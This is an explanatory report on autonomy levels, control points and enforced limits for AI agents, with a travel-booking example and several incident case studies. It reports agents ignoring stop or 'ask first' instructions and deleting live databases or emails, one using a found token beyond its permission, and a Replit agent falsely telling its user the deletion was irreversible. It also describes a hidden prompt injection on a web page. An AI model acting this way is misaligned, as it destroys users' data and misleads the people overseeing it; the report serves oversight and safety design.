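# Autonomy and agency in deployed AI systems, and where people keep control

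## What autonomy and agency mean, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, over several steps to reach a goal. A plain chatbot answers and waits, while an agent edits files, fills in forms, sends messages and spends money. Companies now sell agents for programming, office work and shopping, and advertise them as "autonomous" or "agentic". Philosophers have long written about autonomy and agency, and engineers have used the terms more recently and less consistently. A buyer can't tell from either word how much a product will do before a person sees it. To find out, the buyer has to look at the product's control points, which are the places in its work where a person can set limits, approve, redirect, stop or undo.

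### One task, followed through

Suppose a traveller in Brussels types "book me a trip to Lyon under 400 euros". The software around the model, called the harness, combines that sentence with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, which can search for trains, open web pages and pay by card. The model reads the whole text and produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, which is one action outside its own text. It first requests a train search. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The return fare is 178 euros, and the model next requests a hotel search. Two nights cost 190 euros, which brings the total to 368, so the model requests the two payments, reads the confirmations and tells the traveller that the trip is booked. The loop ends because that last message contains no tool call.

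*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user, and the closing message may be a question instead of an answer. The message is also a less important output than the tickets, which exist whether or not it describes them correctly.

The harness has little control over any of this. GitHub, whose Copilot agent runs the same kind of loop, calls its own software "purely mechanical" because it executes the model's requests and calls the model again, while the model determines when to stop. Developers can set firmer limits. *How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a cap on the number of rounds and another on cost, both off by default. The cost cap covers only the cost of running the model, so it would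 not prevent the agent from booking a 900-euro hotel.

Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers set the steps in advance. A travel site that always searches trains, then hotels, then shows three packages is a workflow even if a model writes the descriptions. In the Lyon case, the model is an agent because it chooses each step based on the last result. If the Friday trains are full, it may try Thursday, or a coach. Because nobody wrote that sequence in advance, nobody could have inspected it before the model ran.

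### Capability, agency and autonomy

The Lyon agent's capability, agency and autonomy can change separately, though sales language tends to treat them as the same thing. Capability is what the agent could do well, agency is the range of actions open to it, and autonomy is how much it does without a person taking part.

With a stronger model in the same harness, the agent finds better connections and misreads fewer fare conditions. It has the same tools and pauses at the same moments, so only its capability has changed. If the model stays the same but the payment tool is removed, the agent can still find the 368-euro trip but can't buy it, so it has less agency. If the payment tool is restored and the harness waits for the traveller's consent before each purchase, the model and tools are the same as in the first case, but the agent has less autonomy.

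This report follows *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) in separating agency from autonomy. The paper treats autonomy as a decision that designers make. In its example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background with no one watching, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. The paper also defines five levels of autonomy based on the role left to the user.

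Other writers define autonomy differently. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. On a strict reading, an agent that could book the whole trip alone but has orders to ask first is autonomous by their definition and much less so by Feng's. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older engineering definition from the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that definition, an unattended program that follows a fixed list of travel sites has little autonomy, however long it runs. Feng's definition is the useful one for working out when a person will see the booking.

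*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how regulators define these systems, objects to describing autonomy in levels. It argues that autonomy is a change of structure, from giving a single answer to running in a loop with tools, and that regulators who treat it as a matter of degree misunderstand how the systems work. The paper is right that the loop is either there or not, and that a large model that only writes text can do less to the world than a small one with write access to a database. But someone still chooses how often the loop pauses for a person, and that does vary by degree.

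Autonomy and agency can be set independently, but each can still constrain the other. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that the less a person is around to correct errors, the narrower the agent's reach should be, unless the model is good enough to manage without correction. In one of their cases, a public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but as the classifier became more accurate, they dropped that step from the live system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. The agent's autonomy rose while its agency stayed the same, and the justification was its improved capability. Safin and Balta's curves for this trade-off are sketches not based on measurements, so designers can use them to decide which direction to adjust a setting,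 but not by how much.

### Where a person can step in

The traveller can act at seven points, in chronological order: choosing the goal and what the agent can access, approving a plan, approving single actions, answering the agent's questions, interrupting the agent, reviewing the result, and undoing it. A product may offer only some of these.

**Choosing the goal and the access.** "Under 400 euros" does not specify whether the hotel counts, which weekend the traveller means or whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable. The person also has to choose what the agent can access. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users of its apps can set each action to run always, to need approval or never to run. A user could let Claude read a calendar freely, for example, but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Some limits do not depend on the model. Safin and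 Balta describe "fencing" a tool; in the Lyon case, the payment tool itself would reject any purchase that took the total past 400 euros. A sandbox similarly provides a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, but it may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies to the command tool that comes with Codex, while tools connected from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. The person makes these choices before the task begins, so they have to anticipate what might go wrong.

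In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. A hotel's web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any agent to forward the last ten messages in the traveller's inbox. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and has outside testers try to break in, but acknowledges that even together these defences are not a guarantee. An agent without access to the inbox cannot forward messages from it, whatever the page contains.

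**Approving a plan.** Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which the model lists the steps it intends to take, and the user edits and approves them before the model carries them out. Our traveller would see a Friday train, two nights near the station and a Sunday return. Reviewing a plan takes a few minutes of thought and some knowledge of the subject, because the flaw is often a missing step. The plan is also written before all the facts are known, so if the chosen hotel is full, the agent is soon doing things the traveller never reviewed.

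**Approving single actions.** A permission prompt lets a person approve or refuse one action before it runs. The traveller sees the exact hotel and the exact sum, which a plan can't guarantee. But the prompts require attention repeatedly, at times that depend on the agent's progress. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. Refusing an action also may not stop the task. In Anthropic's software, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A traveller who rejects one hotel because the whole trip now looks like a bad idea may get a prompt for the next hotel.

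**Answering the agent's questions.** Here the agent starts the exchange. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude is filing expense receipts when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy. The person only has to be reachable and know the answer. However, the model can ask only about gaps it detects. An agent that takes "trip" to mean only transport will book the train and never mention a hotel. Safin and Balta also warn that asking questions too often or too vaguely erodes the user's trust.

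**Interrupting.** *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by the mental effort they require, using a self-parking car as the example. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can stop the car and let it resume once they have passed. Steering clear of a tree's roots requires the driver to take detailed control for a while. Changing the distance at which the car reverses direction requires some understanding of the rule it follows. Similarly, a traveller using a booking agent could pause it, finish the booking by hand, or tell it halfway through to ignore hotels above 80 euros a night. Each intervention requires someone to be watching and to understand what they see, so Herrmann treats review as a precondition of control. An agent can complete a payment in seconds, so a traveller who checks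 a minute later may be too late to stop it.

Two common phrases describe this difference. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person's decision, as it does for plan approval and permission prompts. With a human "on the loop", the system proceeds while a person watches and may step in. If the traveller falls asleep, a system of the first kind leaves the booking unfinished until morning, while one of the second kind buys the tickets. People use these terms loosely, however. Herrmann applies "in the loop" to the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and cites EU guidelines which suggest that this may be neither possible nor desirable.

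**Reviewing the result.** The agent's closing message is the model's own account of its work, so to review that work properly, the traveller has to check the booking confirmations and the card statement. This takes time, which the traveller hoped to save, and requires an independent idea of what a good booking looks like. According to Herrmann, people who over-trust a system miss its errors, while people who under-trust it spend effort on checks that its reliability makes unnecessary.

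Whether an action can be undone depends on the action and on how difficult or expensive it is to reverse, not on who approved it, as Safin and Balta point out. A non-refundable ticket stays non-refundable however carefully the traveller consented to it. Designers can add a reversible step first, such as reserving a seat that the traveller pays for later. Otherwise, the person needs to notice the error in time and have a remedy, such as a backup or a right to cancel. Safin and Balta treat reversibility rather broadly. In the document-sorting case, they count outgoing emails as reversible, partly because an official who receives the wrong item can correct the mistake. But the official may have read it by then, and if it contained someone's personal data, passing it on does not undo the disclosure, so a sent message is better treated as irreversible.

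### What philosophers mean by the two words

Philosophers require more of an agent than having tools. A common view defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which is action caused by the agent's own mental states, such as beliefs and intentions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) starts from this view. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a person who reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe there is some in it. Some philosophers think this definition is too strict, and would also count a person who jumps up to dance on hearing music, without a prior intention, as an agent.

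Autonomy in the strong sense is self-government. This is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the hierarchical view of agency, which they trace to Harry Frankfurt and others. On this view, an agent governs itself by forming attitudes towards its own desires and acting on policies it has made. Unlike a dog, which eats when it is hungry, a person can ask why they eat under stress, disapprove of the habit and adopt a rule against it.

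*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says that AI agents are not known to have mental states in the relevant sense, which suggests that they lack genuine agency. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, goes further and argues that a language model maps inputs to probable outputs, that reasons do not guide those outputs, and that the model does not own them as commitments. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a weaker standard, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call weak reasons-responsiveness. It requires only that in some alternative situation the system would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and would act on it. Current models arguably meet this standard already. For example, the Lyon agent books a coach if its train search returns a notice of a strike.

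Keshet can also explain the coach booking, because a different input produced a different output. Both accounts predict the same booking, so watching more bookings will not decide between them. The accounts differ on whether a learned mapping from inputs to outputs could ever count as acting for a reason. One can also leave that question open and take what philosophers call the intentional stance, describing the agent as if it wanted a cheap fare because that description predicts what it will do.

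One can call the product autonomous in the engineering sense without settling any of this. That sense concerns how much a person takes part in the work, which can be measured from a session log by counting how many actions ran and how many waited for consent. An agent that makes bookings overnight without asking is highly autonomous by this measure, even if nothing in it resembles a belief. A human assistant who must clear every purchase with a manager has little autonomy in this sense but is still a self-governing person.

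### Two definitions of "agent"

The word "agent" has long been hard to define. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, software developer Willison (2025) recalls a remark, in print by 1994, that the question of what an agent is was embarrassing for researchers who built them. Willison once gathered 211 answers on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Willison settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model.

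The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a broader definition. Its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them with "a degree of autonomy", uses tools where its goals call for them and adjusts when inputs or circumstances change. The Lyon agent meets both definitions, but a driverless car meets only the OECD's because Willison's covers only language models. Willison's has the advantage that a programmer can check whether a system meets it by looking at the code, whereas the OECD's does not specify how much autonomy is required.

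The meaning of "agentic" is even less settled. The OECD generally keeps "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over longer periods, so one agent with a credit card would not count. Anthropic's 2024 guide applied "agentic systems" even to workflows with a fixed path. Osmond and Jego, who found no widely adopted binding legal definition, criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor for using the term much as the OECD does, because they think a single model with tools already poses the risks that matter. That is a strong argument for anyone drafting rules. Meanwhile, sellers can apply the word to almost any product, and researchers who compare products have to set their own threshold. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of thirty products, requires among other things that a system can make at least three tool calls without a person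 and change something in the outside world. The Lyon agent would not meet that test without its payment tool.

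## A five-level scale of autonomy, applied to thirty products

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role each one leaves to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This scale compares whole products, while a session log shows how often a person took part in one piece of work. In their illustration, only the user's role changes between levels. The agent keeps the same model, tools and computer, and gets the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. They chose the example systems in June 2025, based on public releases and demonstrations.

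| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | Controls the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User | User, with the agent doing subtasks on request | Control of the plan; calling the agent or approving its actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Taking over and handing back; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent |
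| 3, consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Agent | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Agent | Agent | Approval of consequential actions; setting the conditions for approval | Devin, a programming agent |
| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | An emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

A level 1 agent stays in the background, as Copilot does, until the user calls on it. In a research task, for example, the user decides to read published reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code, but the user makes judgements such as which data source to trust.

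At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites it, perhaps choosing to do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem and the user decides whether to pay for the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over and finish the work.

That last option may disappear at level 3. The user can still comment on the plan, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but has to ask the agent to make any changes. At level 4 the agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It skips articles it can't open, and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval. Before writing the report, a level 4 agent proposes a bulleted document and asks for a yes or no, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants the report to contain.

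At level 5, the user receives the finished report and can only read the activity log or switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments and for material so complex that a person's input would add errors.

The "user" in this scheme can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent may get all its approvals from a model. A buyer who wants a person to approve payments has to ask whether the approver is a person.

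### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify these levels. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which a particular agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. A government institute, a non-profit or a company would then run private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. This would help someone assembling a team of agents, since a team of only level 1 agents would just wait for instructions. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding, for example, a tool that can change a database.

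They sketch an "assisted evaluation" for testing agents. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and an agent that reaches a chosen success rate counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals and refusals, then advice, and so on down the scale until the agent succeeds, then assigns a level based on the help it needed.

This fits badly with their own definition of autonomy as a design decision. A poor booking agent that rarely asks its user anything would get a low level, because it fails when left alone and succeeds only with a lot of advice, yet its customers would be leaving it unattended. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but a certificate ought to state how much the agent will do without help, well or badly.

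### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have long ranked automation in levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Undersea jobs varied too much for fixed automation, and no robot of the time could do them unaided, so designers had to divide the work between an operator and a computer. A presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, lists the ten levels that resulted. At level 1 the human does the whole task. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. The human's part keeps shrinking until level 10, where the computer decides and acts alone.

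Those steps describe one decision, and most jobs contain several. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level, so a single number can't always describe a system's autonomy. The agent that books a trip to Lyon might search for trains and compare fares with no supervision, recommend one hotel, and wait for consent before paying. Parasuraman and his colleagues also considered the consequences of a wrong action when choosing a level, and warned that automation changes people's work and can give them new coordination tasks.

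There are other scales, including the driving levels that carmakers use, and the same number can mean different things on each. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, includes one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant". At that level the AI gives the advice, whereas at Feng's level 3 the user does. The compendium also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although researchers have placed several commercial products at Feng's level 5. Both can be true because one of the compendium's scales reserves "full autonomy" for a system that performs all tasks without oversight, while a product can reach Feng's level 5 by performing one narrow task without the user's involvement.

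### Thirty products at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, applies the scale to products already on the market. Feng also led the work on the scale, so the index shows the scale in use but does not test it independently.

The researchers chose 30 products from 95 candidates and recorded 45 fields of information about each. Seven of them filled in the entries, and a second reviewer checked each one. The team relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, opened accounts where they could, and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. A level in the index therefore reflects what a company documents or displays, and a blank means the researchers found nothing public. The entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025.

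The twelve chat products are mostly at levels 1 to 3. Ordinary Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. The five browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5. After sending a request to Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet, two of the five, a user can't easily steer the agent until it finishes.

The remaining thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents. During design they are at levels 1 to 2, because an employee chooses the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards, sometimes with suggestions from an AI. Once deployed, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a changed database record can start one with nobody present. Employees therefore exercise most of their control before an agent runs, when they have to anticipate what it will receive.

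Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products offer a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live.

Monitoring varies just as much. Ten products show a detailed record of actions and the model's visible reasoning, while six show summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls. For many enterprise agents, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can follow an individual run.

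Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that run on their own do not: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Breeze agents reach level 5 when they are triggered automatically, and the only control the scale requires at that level is an off switch. Breeze may have an undocumented stop button, but customers who rely on the documentation can't plan to use it.

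The AI Agent Index also recorded what companies disclose about safety. Its *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", a phrase it doesn't define, and names four with published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer explains that evaluating the underlying model isn't enough, because behaviour that matters for safety also comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. Even the count of four is lenient, since the index's source for Claude Code's evaluations is the safety document for a model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents.

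The paper counts eight safety fields per product, on topics such as sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. Enterprise agents lack public information in 66% of these fields, browser agents in 60% and chat agents in 44%. Cambridge's February 2026 announcement also ranked chat agents as the best documented, but it placed browser agents slightly below enterprise agents. The sample has only five browser agents, so the order of those two groups depends on a few entries.

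### One product, several levels

The category ranges have many exceptions. Staufer and colleagues class ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code as chat products but place ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Claude Code at levels 1 to 4. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, also spans levels 2 to 4. Claude Code's level depends on a setting. The index compares its plan mode to a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, Claude Code takes many steps without asking the user. Perplexity moves from level 2 to level 5 when the user selects deep research. ChatGPT uses the same chat window to answer questions and act on websites, so users may not foresee which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

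The boundaries between levels are also not sharp. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model writes the plan and the user edits it, which matches Feng's level 2 better than the index's level 1. Definitions of level 5 differ too. Feng's observer can only watch or switch the agent off, while Safin and Balta's 2026 adaptation of the scale lets the person at level 5 intervene.

Level 4 depends heavily on which actions count as consequential. An agent that asks before paying but deletes old emails without asking is at level 4, and so is one that asks before deleting emails but pays without asking. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions need approval, and that a bored user may approve them all.

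The larger limitation is that a level doesn't measure how much damage an action can do. Feng and colleagues come close to this point when they criticise companies' safety policies. Suppose one agent can earn money alone, at level 5, and another can do so once a user clicks "approve", at level 4. A policy might rate the second as safer, though in practice the risks are similar. Two agents at the same level can also pose very different risks, for example if one level 5 agent writes summaries and another transfers funds.

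### A second scale for agency

Safin and Balta deal with this by giving agency a five-level scale of its own:

1. The model works only with the text it receives.
2. It also has safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts and pending records.
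5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

The two scales together separate designs that look alike on either one. Here are five versions of the Lyon agent, each of which the traveller starts in the evening:

| Design | Autonomy | Agency | What the traveller may find in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller picks a train and tells the agent to buy the ticket | 1 | 5 | The ticket they picked |
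| The agent plans the trip and asks before each payment | 4 | 5 | A payment request still waiting |
| The agent alone reserves a seat and a room, both free to cancel | 5 | 4 | A reservation they can drop |
| The agent watches fares all night and lists them | 5 | 3 | A list |
| The agent plans and pays without asking | 5 | 5 | Non-refundable tickets for the wrong weekend |

Safin and Balta consider the first and fourth kinds of design workable even under strict rules, because a person directs every step of the first, and the fourth can't change anything. The last kind has the most potential and is the hardest to deploy. A designer who wants to keep the agent from booking the wrong weekend can lower its autonomy or its agency. Asking before each payment lowers autonomy but takes the traveller's attention. Reserving instead of paying lowers agency and needs none of the traveller's attention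 overnight, but it works only if the railway and the hotel offer free cancellation. Safin and Balta call this "write staging", in which the agent produces something provisional that takes full effect only when someone confirms it.

Rating an action's agency too low can lead designers to leave out a safeguard. Safin and Balta decided against write staging in their document-sorting case, partly because they rated the outgoing emails at agency level 4. If a sent email counts as irreversible, it belongs at level 5, and by their reasoning a draft stage would have been worth considering.

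The agency scale also has gaps. A 5-euro payment and a 50,000-euro payment both count as level 5 if they are hard to reverse. An agent that can only read may still leak secrets if it can open web addresses, because a prompt injection can lead it to put private text into the address it requests.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) keeps Feng's levels and adds twelve scores, each from 1 to 3, including separate ones for reversibility, authority to act, sensitivity of data and "blast radius", which is how widely an error could spread. A 3 on any score, or autonomy level 5, puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger.

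The rule is so cautious that it loses information. Every version of the Lyon agent can access other organisations' systems, which scores a 3, so all five are in the top tier, including the one that only lists fares. A company choosing between them would learn more from the twelve separate scores than from the tier.

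## A deleted database and an emptied inbox: instructions compared with enforced limits

A person who wants an agent to ask before acting can change a setting so that the harness holds each action until they approve it, or can write "ask me first" in the request. A written instruction is quicker and often works. It failed in July 2025 for Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur whose agent deleted a live database, and in February 2026 for Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting the contents of an inbox. On Feng's scale, both had asked to be approvers (level 4), but the software let their agents run at level 5.

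### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was using it to make a front end for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had built the whole app on Replit, used Replit's own database and worked with the agent for nine days.

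Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Another standing instruction was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. But the agent still had write access to the live production database, and it deleted the data. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

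Lemkin had no chance to interrupt, and returned to the project to find the records gone. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces an 18 July post in which Lemkin complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and that a one-click restore existed for such mistakes. Replit recovered the data. According to Geeks Around Globe, the company's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer.

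Much of the coverage, including Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, focused on the agent's "confession" that it had panicked and made a catastrophic error. This confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, and this agent had just produced a wrong one about the backups.

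### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email. Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", ran it on a Mac mini. It had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue then connected the real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

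When the agent started deleting, Yue sent it stop commands from a phone, but they had no effect. Yue later posted screenshots of the commands. PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026) quotes Yue's post about what happened next: "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

Accounts of the damage differ, so it is uncertain how many emails, if any, were permanently lost. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports "hundreds". The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete them.

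Yue suggested that the real inbox may have been too big. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes how a long session fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The software then compresses the earlier text to make room, a step called compaction, and an instruction can be lost in the process. Another possible cause is a line left in the files from which OpenClaw reads its standing instructions. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find there, but thought she might have missed something.

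IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that the agent later apologised in writing and promised that it would not happen again. Such a promise gives the user no new protection, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

OpenClaw has since documented permission modes for commands on the host computer. In "auto" mode, commands on an approved list run immediately, and the rest go to an automatic reviewer, which passes them to a person if it can't safely approve them. In "full" mode, every command runs without prompts. It's unclear whether the accident had anything to do with these modes. A user who connects an inbox still has to decide what the mail account itself will allow.

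### A third deletion, in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The company's founder, Crane, published a timeline in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers try changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had come across. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed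 such deletions, and advises some scepticism about details that come from the chatbot.

The volume held the live data and the backups. Railway's interface let a single call delete both without confirmation, and Crane gave this more weight than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The outage lasted 30 hours, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported, and PocketOS rebuilt what it could by hand before eventually recovering the data.

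### Why an instruction can fail

The user's instruction is only a sentence or two of the text that the harness sends the model each round, alongside error messages, other standing instructions and perhaps the contents of hundreds of emails. All of this text influences which action the model requests next. "Don't delete anything" usually has a strong influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't request a deletion to clear an error, for example.

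After compaction, the instruction may have no influence at all because it is no longer in the text. That also explains why weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox gave Yue so little evidence. If the small inbox never filled the context window, the trial never included compaction, which probably caused the failure. A stop command typed into a chat is also an instruction, so it works only if the harness delivers it in time and the model acts on it.

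An enforced limit is set in software separate from the model. If a mail server has given the agent permission only to read, the server rejects every request to delete, even if the model has lost track of what the user wanted. *Sandbox*, OpenAI's guide for Codex, mainly makes the point that the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. Companies also train models to follow rules about when to stop, which makes accidents less likely but not impossible, and the user can't inspect how likely they still are.

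A rule written into code isn't necessarily an enforced limit, as OpenAI found when it built a sandbox for Windows. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first prototype that tried to block internet access by changing settings that programs normally check. Codex pointed their traffic at a dead address, so ordinary tools such as Git, which tracks versions of code, couldn't connect. But a program that didn't check those settings could open its own connection. Wiesen calls this block "advisory" and replaced it with a firewall rule, which the restricted program can't opt out of.

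### Four limits that would have helped

The first is to keep test data and live data apart. An agent building an app can test it on a development copy instead of the real records, and a person can decide when changes go live. If Lemkin's agent had been able to reach only such a copy, the same command would have deleted some test contacts. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent reached live data because it found a token that worked in both environments.

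So the credentials have to be narrow too. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission, and anyone who holds it, including an agent, can do whatever it permits. Yue asked only for suggestions, so read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough and would have made deletion impossible. Crane's company needed a token that worked only in staging, or at least one that couldn't delete volumes.

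A related technique is to hide secret keys from the agent. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents three prototype sandboxes in which an intermediary program adds the key to each approved request after it leaves the sandbox. The agent can use the service without seeing the key, so it can't leak the key or try it elsewhere. But this doesn't limit what the key can do, so if the service accepts deletions with that key, the intermediary will add it to a deletion request just as it would to any other.

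Backups should be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. Lemkin got the data back because the deletion hadn't touched Replit's checkpoints, while PocketOS lost its backups in the same call that deleted its data. Replit's rollback also discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so a shop that rolls back to Monday loses Tuesday's orders. The user also has to know that the backup exists, and can't rely on the agent to tell them.

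The last limit is a stop control outside the agent. Yue needed a way to end the program or withdraw its access to the mailbox from her phone, without relying on the model to read a message and comply. She could stop it at the Mac mini, but she had to run to it. Even a good stop control would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, because nobody would have used it in time.

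### How Codex combines a sandbox with approvals

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex. The sandbox determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask before going further.

By default, Codex may edit files and run commands in the workspace, which is the folder where the user started it plus some temporary folders. It can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but its commands have no internet access. The operating system enforces these limits on every command and any program that a command starts, so the agent can't get around them by writing and running a script.

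Some folders stay read-only even inside the workspace, including ".git", where Git stores the code's history, and ".codex", which can hold Codex's own settings. An agent can therefore wreck the current files but not their recorded history, and it can't loosen its limits by editing a settings file. If a folder has no version history, Codex recommends starting in a read-only mode.

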